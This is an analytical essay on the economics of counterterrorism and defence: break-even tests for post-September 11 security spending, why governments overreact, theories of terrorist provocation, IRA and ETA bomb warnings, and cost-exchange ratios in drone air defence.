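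The United States could still pay for pandemic relief and another war, which is better evidence that the response to September 11 had not exhausted it. In 2020 and 2021 Congress approved around $5 trillion of pandemic relief, and investors lent the money at very low interest rates. In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and the Pentagon asked for another $200 billion to fight it, Fortune reported.

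The response made Americans poorer by about $17,000 each and narrowed the choices of later governments. Veterans' care rose from 2.4 percent of the federal budget in 2001 to 4.9 percent in 2020, while the number of living veterans fell by more than a quarter. *The Long-Term Costs of United States Care for Veterans* (Bilmes 2021) found that most of the bill for those who served after September 11 had not yet come due. This spending limits later governments because Congress can cancel a weapon far more easily than a disability pension. Extra borrowing may also raise interest rates for everyone else, as Costs of War argues. That effect was probably small in the 2010s, when rates were close to zero, but it matters more now.

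The United States came closest to exhaustion in Afghanistan. It withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban took the country back. The United States could have paid for another twenty years of war, but few politicians still believed that staying would achieve much. The Soviet Union, which withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989, had also lost the will to fight there long before it ran out of money.

### The break-even test

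A rich country can afford a response and still waste its money on it. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, proposed a simple way to check. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, left the wars aside and worked out how many attacks the extra domestic spending would have to deal with to be worth its cost. They started from a standard formula:

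yearly benefit = attacks per year × loss per attack × reduction in risk

Spending breaks even when the benefit equals the cost. Rearranging gives

attacks per year = added spending / (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

By one estimate, yearly security spending was $75 billion higher in 2009 than in 2001, after inflation. Federal domestic security programmes account for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion.

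They set the loss per attack at $100 million, which they consider high for the small attacks that had become typical. Their example is the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in May 2010.

The reduction in risk is 45 percent. They assumed that the security measures already in place before September 11, together with a more watchful public, removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points. Only 5 percent of the original risk would then remain, which is a very generous view of how well the money worked. The result is

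$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day.

If 1,667 attacks would otherwise occur each year and the new spending stops 45 percent of them, it stops 750, which at $100 million each comes to $75 billion. The older measures stop another 50 percent. But Mueller and Stewart also define the attack rate as the rate with the older measures still working. On that definition, the new spending stops 45 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 90 percent, and the threshold should be 833 attacks. Their headline figure may therefore be too high by a factor of two. Their conclusion holds even at the lower figure, because nobody has found evidence that two Times Square-style bombings would otherwise occur every day.

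The same test works with lives instead of attacks. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) took yearly spending of $72 billion and a value of $15 million per life saved, from a study for DHS, and found that the programmes would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to justify their cost. By the Cato Institute's later figures (2022), terrorists of all kinds had killed about a dozen people a year in the United States since September 11. Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) put the threshold at nearly 11,500 lives. Most of the difference comes from the value placed on a life, since $75 billion divided by 11,500 is about $6.5 million.

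But officials in late 2001 had to act on what they believed then. Intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives might be in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that every security expert expected "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks over several years. If each attack cost $200 billion, preventing fewer than one a year would have justified the spending. The initial spending was therefore defensible, even though it was based on bad information.

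By 2005 officials had better information about the threat. The FBI reported that it had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States, yet spending kept rising, and officials rarely checked whether it was worthwhile. When DHS began installing full-body scanners in 2010, at $1.2 billion a year, Congress's auditors said a cost-benefit analysis was important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one.

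### Delays and deaths on the road

The $75 billion does not include losses to passengers. Mueller and Stewart estimate that airport screening delays cost passengers $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over the decade. Longer queues also lead some people to drive short distances they would otherwise have flown. Driving is much more dangerous, and Mueller and Stewart estimate that this switch causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

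That figure comes from a 2007 study by the economist Garrick Blalock and colleagues. They measured how passenger numbers changed as airports brought in the new checks, and found that baggage screening reduced traffic by about 6 percent. From that drop, they estimated that people driving instead of flying led to about 129 extra deaths in the last three months of 2002. Over a full year, that rate gives a little over 500 deaths.

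Extending an estimate from one quarter to a whole decade is risky because screening was new in 2002, many travellers later got used to it, and air traffic recovered. Five hundred deaths are also little more than 1 percent of the roughly 43,000 people who died on American roads that year, so the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The increase in road deaths is much more certain than its size.

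In a separate estimate for the period just after the attacks, researchers compared actual road deaths with the number expected from earlier trends, the weather and similar factors. They found as many as 2,300 excess deaths by the end of 2003, about three-quarters of the number who died on September 11. Some of these people were probably avoiding aeroplanes because of the screening and others because they were afraid of hijackers. The two estimates overlap in time, so they should not be added together.

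If the estimate of 500 deaths a year is even roughly right, airport security had to save several hundred people a year from terrorists to avoid causing more deaths than it prevented. Mueller and Stewart value those deaths at $3.2 billion a year and also list private security, insurance premiums and output lost to security rules. Including everything in their table except the wars raises the yearly cost from $75 billion to $132 billion, and the break-even point from 1,667 attacks to about 2,900.

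### What the test may miss

Supporters of the spending point out that no foreign group has carried out another large attack on American soil. Sceptics answer that nobody can prove a negative, as Rowland reports. Mueller and Stewart offer some evidence about what the spending stopped. They note that passengers and crew subdued men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009, and that a street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square. Most of the plots the authorities exposed were at an early stage, and Mueller and Stewart argue that even if every one had succeeded, they would have killed far fewer than 3,000 people a year.

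This evidence is a poor measure of deterrence, because a plot that someone abandons because cockpit doors now lock leaves no trace, and the people who get caught may be the least competent. But the test already assumes that the new spending eliminated nearly all of the remaining danger, so the disagreement is about how many attacks would otherwise have happened. Britain appears to face a greater internal threat than the United States and spends proportionately less than half as much on domestic security, yet it has not suffered anything like several major bombings a week. The comparison is rough, since Britain also benefits from American intelligence.

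The wars may explain why few attacks came, since American forces had destroyed al-Qaeda's camps and killed or captured many of its planners. If so, the domestic spending would be even harder to justify, but part of the reduction in attacks would be due to a war whose cost the test leaves out.

A more serious objection is that one rare catastrophe can outweigh thousands of small attacks. Keeping the $75 billion and the 45 percent but changing the loss per attack gives these thresholds:

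| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Times Square car bomb | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London transport bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | about 1 a year |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

One September 11 a year is still implausible. One nuclear explosion every thirty years is also unlikely, but a careful person could not dismiss it as easily, and no historical record exists from which to calculate the odds. The spending would produce a net benefit of $150 billion a year if the annual chance of an explosion were 10 percent, but a net loss of $53 billion a year if it were 1 percent.

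Mueller and Stewart reply that a government worried about nuclear terrorism should spend its money on preventing it. That seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the last row of the table. A body scanner can't detect a bomb in a shipping container, so general security spending cannot plausibly reduce nuclear risk by 45 percent. If it reduced that risk by 5 percent, the threshold would be one explosion every three or four years.

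The response can also make an attack catastrophic. City Journal concludes from its tally that preventing such attacks "carries immense value", since a single one can cost trillions. The arithmetic supports this, because counting the whole $8.2 trillion as the loss per attack lowers the formula's threshold to about one attack every fifty years, and the spending starts to look like a bargain. Mueller and Stewart think the sensible lesson is to restrain the next overreaction, while City Journal considers such restraint unrealistic and likely to invite further aggression. Both can be partly right, because a government that knows it will overreact has good reason to spend more on prevention but would save much more by learning restraint.

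Counting only deaths and damaged buildings also misses the real harm done by fear. Critics whom Mueller and Stewart discuss in an article comparing terrorism with bathtub accidents argue that terrorism damages psychological well-being, undermines trust and leaves people feeling helpless. Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) says there is a plausible case for spending more to save a life from terrorism than from cancer or traffic, but that this does not justify unlimited spending. If fear makes every attack ten times as costly as its physical damage, the threshold for a Times Square bomb is 167 attacks a year, or nearly one every two days. Security can also spread fear, since an armed guard reminds passers-by of the threat.

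The attack rate may not stay low. Hoffman, in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared*, argues that drones and radicalised young people have left the country vulnerable to new kinds of attack. If so, drone defences could have a very different break-even point from airport scanners. The test allows for this, since analysts apply it to one programme at a time once they have the numbers, and Mueller and Stewart accept that individual measures may well pass.

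### The wars by the same arithmetic

The method is cruder when applied to the wars, because governments fight for several reasons at once, but it still helps in judging how much of the $8 trillion was excessive as counterterrorism. At $200 billion per attack, the $2.89 trillion for Iraq and Syria would have had to prevent more than fourteen attacks on the scale of September 11 to break even. Al-Qaeda took years to prepare that attack, and Iraq was not helping it plan more.

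The Bush administration said it feared that Saddam Hussein might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. In late 2002 the White House budget director expected a war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. If a nuclear explosion would cost $5 trillion, a $60 billion invasion had to lower the chance of one by only 1.2 percentage points to justify its cost. At $2.89 trillion, it had to lower the chance by 58 points. Much of the mistake was therefore underestimating the cost of the war. Linda Bilmes, a Harvard specialist in war budgets, told Fortune that "Wars cost more than we expect." The threat was also weaker than officials claimed. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq before the invasion and reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme, so by March 2003 even a 1.2-point reduction was hard to justify.

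In Afghanistan, the early spending is much easier to justify than the later spending. The first year of operations cost around $20 billion, drove al-Qaeda out of its sanctuary and scattered its leaders. That was worth doing if it lowered the chance of another September 11 by ten percentage points, which it very probably did. Costs of War estimates that the war cost more than $2 trillion through 2019, equivalent to the losses from ten September 11s. Most of that money was spent trying to build and defend an Afghan state after al-Qaeda's leaders had fled to Pakistan.

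## Why do rich defenders overreact, and when does provoking them pay?

American spending on domestic security kept rising even after the threat had proved smaller than officials first feared. Officials who overspend may be acting sensibly from their own point of view, because frightened voters will punish them much more readily for an attack than for wasting a billion dollars. Attackers can try to exploit this, but trying has ruined several groups.

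### Fear that ignores the odds

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotion makes differences in probability matter much less than they should, though he accepts that people usually consider the odds to some extent. He adds that frightened citizens then demand government action against very unlikely dangers.

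*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants imagined facing a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 among those facing a 1 percent chance and $10 among those facing a 99 percent chance. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance as a 1 percent chance, still well short of the 99-fold difference in probability.

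Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked 67 Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the risk, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Dividing each median payment by the risk gives the implied value of preventing one case of cancer.

| Description | Risk removed | Median payment | Implied value per cancer prevented |
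|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $25 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 1,000,000 | $200 | $200 million |

Among students who read the gruesome description, the median offer was higher for removing the smaller risk. This is probably noise, since each group had only 13 to 20 members and the mean offer was higher for the larger risk ($250 versus $211). But in an earlier run at the University of Chicago, students who read the gruesome description offered a median of $100 at both levels of risk.

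All these payments were hypothetical. The theory behind the shock experiment is also in some doubt. A large 2018 project failed to reproduce another result from the same article, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. That result concerned attractive prizes, so the failure does not directly contradict the finding about shocks. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report a revised shock experiment in which people asked the same price to accept a 1 percent chance as a 100 percent chance.

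Terrorism is easy to picture, and it makes people angry as well as afraid. In one study that Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which would also have covered terrorism. In another, outrage about nuclear waste had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk. Sunstein thinks terrorists have a working knowledge of all this (*Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, 2003). The historian John Lynn believes terrorists often seek outrage more than fear, because "outrage gets your enemy to do dumb things" (quoted in the University of Illinois' *Responses to terrorism require reasoning, not outrage*, 2019).

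Sunstein concedes that concentrating on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. American officials were roughly in that position in late 2001. Reassurance also has some value. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to the sound of police horses at night, which calms people better than a squad car even if the car catches more criminals.

### Why officials buy security that voters can see

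Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point. It prevents $100 million of expected loss and wastes the other $900 million. The waste is less than $3 for each of about 340 million Americans, so almost nobody will notice it. But if an official cancels the programme and an attack follows, the public will blame the official, even if the programme would not have stopped the attack. *Countering Terrorism* (2016) describes public demand for an effective response as almost impossible to resist.

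Voters also struggle to judge how much protection they are getting. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that divides its effort between visible and hidden measures. Visible measures, such as airport guards, protect against one method of attack, while hidden measures, such as infiltrating a terrorist group, work against all of them.

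In the model, terrorists can bomb trains if guards make hijacking harder, so some of the money spent at airports only moves the danger elsewhere. A government that cared only about safety would account for this and put much of its effort into infiltration. But voters can reward only what they see, so a government that wants re-election spends more on visible measures than is best for the country. The problem gets worse when terrorists have more methods to choose from, or when politicians care less about terrorism than voters do.

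Bueno de Mesquita's model explains how a government can misdirect its spending even if the total is right. For example, a government can buy too many scanners and too little intelligence. Mueller and Stewart's figure of 1,667 attacks a year suggests that American spending was also excessive.

Electoral pressure can make people less safe. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government that needs help from a minority community to prevent attacks. When voters care more about terrorism, the government steps up the measures it controls directly, the community cooperates less, and security may fall.

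### Why temporary measures last

Fear fades faster than the measures it produces. Sunstein notes that many people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, but the number who hold it then falls steadily as memories fade. Wright (2017), who studied terrorism in Western Europe, argues that slow policymaking and sunk costs often keep states from changing their counterterrorism tactics much.

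Keeping a security measure can make sense even if buying it did not. Once a government has paid for scanners, removing them saves only the running costs, and the scanners may be worth that much. Their staff and suppliers will argue that they are. An official who wants to remove them also risks being blamed for the next attack.

Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament renewed or replaced it for 25 years, then made many of its powers permanent in 2000. American airports made most passengers take off their shoes from 2006 until 2025, a rule usually traced to one man's failed attempt to blow up an airliner in December 2001. So an attacker may need to frighten a government only once to impose a burden that lasts for decades, though it can hardly predict which measures will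 last.

### Five ways for a weak group to use violence

Kydd and Walter treat terrorist attacks as costly signals, actions that persuade people because a bluffer would not take them. They distinguish five strategies.

| Strategy | Whom the group wants to persuade | What it wants them to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The enemy government | The group can keep imposing heavy costs |
| Intimidation | The population | The group can punish disobedience and the government cannot stop it |
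| Provocation | Its own side's population | The government is evil and people must resist it |
| Spoiling | The enemy government | Moderates on the group's side cannot be trusted to keep a peace deal |
| Outbidding | Its own side's population | The group will fight harder than its rivals |

One attack can serve several of these purposes, and Kydd and Walter think September 11 was probably both attrition and provocation. They use "provocation" only for attacks meant to make the government hurt civilians in the group's own community, so that moderates come over to the group's side. The term doesn't cover an attack meant to cause a pointless airport closure.

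Kydd and Walter argue that provocation works only if the government is capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people whose support the group wants, and one that never punishes indiscriminately cannot be provoked. Many democracies fall in between, and their voters want to see them act. In one of Kydd and Walter's examples, the Spanish government spent years answering attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA with repression of the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even if they did not condone the attacks.

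### What a harsh response tells moderates

Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, explains why repression might change moderates' minds. Moderates want a settlement but do not know whether the government would ever accept a fair one. They learn little from how it negotiates, since even a reasonable government bargains hard, but they learn more from massive retaliation.

As an invented example, suppose moderates initially see a 30 percent chance that the government is hostile to them. A hostile government would respond harshly to an attack 90 percent of the time, and a well-meaning one 30 percent. After a harsh response, moderates would raise their estimate that the government is hostile to 56 percent. After a restrained one, they would lower it to 6 percent, so a group that tries to provoke a government and fails may leave it more popular than before.

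These inferences hold only if the government had a choice. If a well-meaning government had no precise way to respond and would also have been harsh 90 percent of the time, moderates would learn nothing and the figure would stay at 30 percent. Kydd and Walter, drawing on work by Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, similarly argue that a government that could have responded precisely but chose not to reveals that it does not care about the people it hurt.

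In *The Propaganda of the Deed*, Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson (2007) add another route to radicalisation, in which counterterrorism can damage the local economy and the resulting poverty can help extremists even if nobody's opinion of the government changes. They show that attempts to mobilise support in these ways can succeed or fail. Bueno de Mesquita told WashU that security depends on perceptions as well as physical facts.

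Lake also explains when such violence benefits the extremists. Outcomes can be placed on a scale from 0, where the government gets everything it wants, to 1, where the extremists do. Suppose a fight today would leave the extremists at 0.10, and the government would concede another 0.05 to avoid fighting, so the best deal they can get is 0.15. If violence sets them back 0.02, it benefits them only if the support they gain raises their expected result in a later fight above 0.17. That may not take many recruits. Lake presents this as an informal argument rather than a full model, and calls his reading of bin Laden's intentions somewhat speculative.

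### Why a government might knowingly take the bait

A government that understood all this might still respond harshly. *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerilla Attacks* (Carter, 2013) presents a simple game in which both sides know everything. The group decides whether to attack, and the government then decides whether to respond with force.

Let *v* be what the group gains from the attack itself, after its costs. Let *h* be the total human damage a forceful response would do, and *α* the share of that damage that falls on the group rather than on civilians. The government benefits from hurting the group and loses from hurting civilians, so

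government's gain from responding = *αh* − (1 − *α*)*h* = (2*α* − 1)*h*

The damage from the attack does not appear because it has already happened. The government responds whenever *α* is above one half. The group wants the opposite from the response, so its total payoff is

group's payoff = *v* − (2*α* − 1)*h*

With *v* = 4, *h* = 10 and *α* = 0.6, the government gains 2 by responding. The group loses 2 from the response but still comes out 2 ahead, so it attacks. Carter calls this provocation, and it does explain why a well-informed government would use force. But the group would have done better with no response, since it would have kept all 4. This differs from the trap Marighella described, because the group only tolerates the response and the government is right to respond.

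The trap appears once the government faces a political penalty for doing nothing. Carter mentions a version of the game with such a penalty and says the main results are the same, but the penalty changes who benefits from the response. Suppose voters would punish inaction by an amount worth 4 to the government, and a response would be less precise, with *α* = 0.4. Everyone involved can see that responding now does the country 2 of net harm, but it spares the government the penalty of 4, so the government responds. The group ends up with 6, more than if the government had held back.

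### Carter's evidence from Western Europe

Carter tested his theory on more than 9,700 attacks by domestic groups in Western Europe between 1950 and 2004, keeping only countries that were democracies at the time. He classified attacks on civilians as terrorist and attacks on soldiers or police as guerrilla. He counted a response as forceful only if soldiers, police or secret services used physical force in direct reaction to that attack. He also constructed 6,073 cases in which an active group did not attack.

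Carter first estimated how likely governments were to respond to each kind of attack, then used those probabilities to estimate which kind of attack groups chose. Governments used force after nearly 10 percent of guerrilla attacks but only about 1 percent of terrorist attacks. Groups were more likely to attack security forces when the last crackdown had hurt many civilians and few of their own members. They were much less likely to launch guerrilla attacks when they could expect more than about three of their members to be killed, injured or convicted. Carter concludes that groups use guerrilla attacks to provoke governments and terrorist attacks to avoid a forceful response.

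Right-wing governments were more likely to respond to guerrilla attacks with force. The chance was about 4 percent for a government of average political leanings and about 7 percent for a clearly more right-wing one. Theory had not settled whether such governments would use more force or less. Kydd and Walter expected hard-line voters to demand more force, but also noted that a hawkish government can more credibly claim to be doing something effective in secret.

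Carter thinks governments rarely use force after terrorist attacks because they cannot aim it well. On average, only 22 percent of the damage from their responses to terrorism fell on the attacking group, compared with 53 percent after guerrilla attacks. But the 22 percent average covers only cases where governments responded, and under the rule in his basic game, most of them should not have. The average may also be unreliable because it rests on fewer than a hundred responses. Still, these governments seem to have responded because they felt they had to do something.

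The study is weaker evidence about motives than its conclusion suggests, because Carter inferred what groups wanted from what they did. In the version he later published, *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (2015), he claims only that guerrilla attacks are "sometimes associated" with provoking force. Wright, also studying Western Europe, finds that ideology predicts targets more consistently than other strategic considerations do, so a group may attack the police because it hates them, whether or not it wants a crackdown.

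Research on Israel supports the idea that precision matters. Carter cites a 2010 study by Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor, who found that suicide attacks rose after Israel demolished Palestinian homes indiscriminately and fell after it demolished the homes of known group members. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth found that Israeli repressive actions from 1987 to 2004 were either unrelated to later terrorism or followed by more of it, while conciliatory ones were generally followed by less. Such patterns are hard to interpret because a government that expects more attacks will probably repress more. In a later study of demolitions, summarised by Peace Science Digest, Michael Freedman and Klor describe the findings on selective and indiscriminate measures as mixed. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of the field, lists both benefits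 and drawbacks for every type of measure.

### Bomb warnings and the price of being believed

Kydd and Walter argue that talk alone rarely changes minds. If al-Qaeda had threatened on 10 September 2001 to kill 3,000 Americans, the threat might have caused concern, but it would have provoked a far smaller response than the attacks did. A bomb threat by telephone can still empty a railway station if the caller belongs to a group that has bombed stations before.

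The political scientist Joseph Brown examines such messages in *Force of Words* (2020), a book about terrorist threats. Groups have good reason to warn truthfully when killing civilians would lose them support, but the government still has to decide whether to believe them. Suppose evacuating a station costs £1 million and would prevent £100 million in harm if the bomb is real. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being genuine, and warnings from a group with even a modest record of honesty can easily exceed that threshold.

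Anyone can phone in a bomb warning, so the police have difficulty telling which are real. The IRA used recognised code words to set its warnings apart from hoaxes, but the system did not always work. On 18 February 1991, hours after a bomb exploded at London's Paddington station, a caller warned of bombs at the capital's main-line stations. The police, who received many hoax calls, did not evacuate the stations at once. A bomb at Victoria killed one man and injured dozens of people, and the authorities then closed every main-line station in London.

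After that, ignoring a coded warning would have been hard to defend. In April 1997, calls using IRA code words emptied Aintree racecourse of about 60,000 people just before the Grand National, Britain's most famous horse race. Police found no bomb, and the race took place two days later. The calls cost almost nothing, but the IRA had built its credibility through years of real bombings. Each false alarm reduces that credibility, so governments will eventually ignore warnings from a group that only bluffs.

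Warnings can also backfire badly on the group. In June 1987 ETA telephoned warnings about a bomb in a Barcelona supermarket. The police searched and found nothing, nobody evacuated the shop, and the explosion killed 21 people. Huge crowds marched against ETA afterwards.

### Restraint, and groups that got more than they wanted

Carter's figures suggest that governments can resist provocation. Even after guerrilla attacks, they held back from immediate force about nine times out of ten. Lake notes that in the 1970s governments mostly responded to airline hijackings with limited security screening.

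Leaders who show restraint don't always lose office, even after terrible attacks. After the 1983 bombing in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, President Reagan withdrew the marines from Lebanon, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states. India did not attack Pakistan after gunmen from a Pakistani group killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008. Its ruling coalition won the next election six months later with more seats than before. Two cases are weak evidence, and voters might have been less forgiving if another attack had followed. Unlike India's restraint, Reagan's withdrawal was also a concession, and bin Laden later cited it as proof of American weakness.

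A successful provocation doesn't guarantee a group's survival either. In July 1983 the Tamil Tigers killed 13 soldiers in an ambush in northern Sri Lanka. Mobs, some with official help, then murdered hundreds and perhaps thousands of Tamils, and large numbers of recruits joined the Tigers and other militant groups. The Tigers gained a great deal from that reaction, whether or not they had wanted it. But in 2009 the Sri Lankan army destroyed the group in an offensive that, according to a United Nations panel, may have killed as many as 40,000 civilians.

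Carter cites the historian Walter Laqueur's argument that Armenian rebels in the 1890s attacked Turks in the hope that savage retaliation would radicalise other Armenians. The retaliatory massacres killed perhaps 100,000 people or more, but the rebels did not win independence. The leaders of the Red Army Faction, a small West German group that admired Marighella, recognised this danger and warned in 1971 against being pushed into confrontations that could only end in defeat.

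### Gaining recruits and draining money

Most of this research is about provocation as a way to gain recruits, which requires a population that might join the group and a government whose violence falls on that population. A group that only wants to drain the government's money needs neither, because scanners, guards and evacuations can cost billions while radicalising few moderates.

The group's two aims, draining the defender's money and gaining recruits, can conflict. A government that avoids hurting civilians denies the group recruits, but it may pay heavily for the intelligence this requires. Indiscriminate repression may be cheaper, at least at first, but it brings the group more recruits. The invasion of Iraq served both aims, since it brought recruits to al-Qaeda and cost the United States a great deal of money.

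Kydd and Walter argue that the more the United States spends on security measures of doubtful value, the better an attrition strategy will work against it. Lake doubts that a group that knows it is weak would start a contest over who runs out of resources first. High leverage, where the defender loses far more than the attacker spends, partly answers him, but it is not enough by itself to exhaust a rich enemy.

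There is much less evidence on draining money. Carter's main measure of government response leaves out budgets, airport closures and new laws, so it cannot show whether groups choose targets by how much the defender will spend. The bomb warnings are more relevant, because the group wanted disruption and could cause it without killing anyone. The IRA could cause disruption with a telephone call, but only because the police knew that some of its bombs were real.

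## When does it matter that defence costs more than attack?

Air defence offers better evidence than terrorism about draining an opponent's resources, because both sides use up weapons that analysts can count and price. The figure that gets the most attention is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping an attack with the cost of launching it. Stopping an attack often costs ten or a hundred times as much, but firing is often still the right decision. A bad ratio becomes dangerous when the attacker can keep adding weapons and the defender can't keep up. For rich states, the obstacle is usually slow production rather than lack of money.

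### What a drone and its interceptors cost

The usual example of a cheap weapon is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that can fly 2,000 kilometres and explodes when it reaches its target. Russia builds its own version. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, assumes a price of $35,000. Published estimates run from $20,000 to $80,000, and Phenomenal World (2026) calls the usual way of producing them unscientific. The highest comes from one analyst's inspection of a captured drone's parts.

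Interceptor prices are more reliable, at least for the American missiles. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* takes its air-to-air missile prices from budget documents, and Small Wars Journal gives $3.9 million for the current Patriot missile. The Coyote and Stinger prices appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *CNAS Report Calls for Urgent Investment in Counter-Drone Defenses*. The price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, is what its maker claimed to Fox News.

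| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $1,400 | 0.04 |
| Laser-guidance kit for an unguided rocket (APKWS) | $15,000–20,000 | about 0.5 |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $125,000 | 4 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
| Stinger shoulder-fired missile | $480,000 | 14 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | 111 |

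These ratios hold only if every shot hits. If a Coyote hits half the time, each kill costs $250,000 on average and the ratio rises to 7. The cheapest weapons also have short ranges, so a defender needs more of them in more places. A rocket fired from a fighter jet costs far more than its guidance kit once the cost of the flight is included.

### Three comparisons that can disagree

Suppose a state with a military budget of $10 billion sends 1,000 drones, costing $35 million in total, against a state with a budget of $1 trillion. The defender fires one interceptor at each drone and hits every time. Apart from the weapon prices, these numbers are invented.

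The price comparison is between the cost of the interceptors and the cost of the drones. A second comparison is between the cost of the interceptors and the damage they prevent, which depends on the drones' targets. Drones aimed at radars and refineries might do an average of $5 million of damage each, while a mixture of real drones and decoys might average $2 million. The third comparison is between the shares of their budgets that the two sides spend on the exchange. The attacker has spent 0.35 percent of its budget.

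| Interceptor | Total cost | Multiple of attacker's cost | Net saving at $5 million per drone | Net saving at $2 million per drone | Share of defender's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | $0.13 billion | 4 | $4.9 billion | $1.9 billion | 0.01% |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 billion | 29 | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.10% |
| Patriot | $3.9 billion | 111 | $1.1 billion | −$1.9 billion | 0.39% |

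The AMRAAM saves money in both cases despite its high price, and it uses a smaller share of the defender's budget than the drones use of the attacker's. The Patriot saves money only if the drones are dangerous, and even then it uses up the richer defender's budget slightly faster than the drones use up the attacker's.

Analysts often stop at the first comparison, but the CSIS study of Russian strikes goes a little further. It calculates that each successful strike costs Russia about $350,000, since fewer than one Shahed in ten reaches its target, and concludes that firing a $1 million missile at a Shahed loses the defender more than $600,000. This figure is the defender's cost per shot minus the attacker's cost per hit, and it leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have destroyed. If the drone is heading for a transformer that costs $5 million and takes a year to replace, the missile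 costs far less than the damage it could prevent.

Shiffer (2024), in *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, argues for counting the ships that survive and the sea lanes that stay open. This is the right test for a single shot but a poor guide to a long campaign, because a defender who followed it would fire at every dangerous drone until no interceptors were left.

None of the three comparisons includes the cost of being ready. In *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that equipping a typical American base against small drones would cost $74 million, plus $5 million a year in support. CBO expects the equipment to last four or five years, so the full defence costs roughly $20 million to $24 million a year per base. The United States has 824 military installations. Protecting them all to that standard would cost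 between $16 billion and $19 billion a year, even if no drone ever came. The defender has to pay at every base because an attacker with one $2,000 quadcopter can choose any of them. But the defender doesn't have to buy the full defence everywhere, and CBO's cheapest option, a set of handheld jammers, costs about $1 million per base.

### Nitze's criterion

American officials worked out when the relative cost of defence and attack matters in a debate over nuclear missiles. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against Soviet missiles. Critics objected that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it by building more missiles or cheap decoys. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, answered in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), he said a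 defence should be deployed only if it worked, could survive attack and was "cost-effective at the margin".

The last condition means that adding enough defence to offset one more missile must cost less than the missile. If it does, the other side gains nothing by building more missiles and may as well negotiate. If it costs more, each new defence gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. Soviet negotiators threatened to do this when they warned that SDI would force them to enlarge their missile force.

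Nitze's criterion suits two rivals with similar budgets in a race that has no obvious end. A defender a hundred times richer than its enemy can afford a cost ratio of 29 for as long as its supplies last, so the criterion is too strict for it. The criterion is also too strict when the attacker cannot expand because its factories are damaged or it has run out of launchers. It is about what happens if both sides keep going, so a defender that can end the contest early doesn't need to meet it.

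Nobody found out whether SDI would have met it, because the United States never deployed the shield. A Soviet source cited in the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* estimated that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the shield, which implies that the defence would cost 50 to 100 times as much as the countermeasures. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute that supported SDI, thought countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than critics said. Both had an obvious interest in the estimates they gave.

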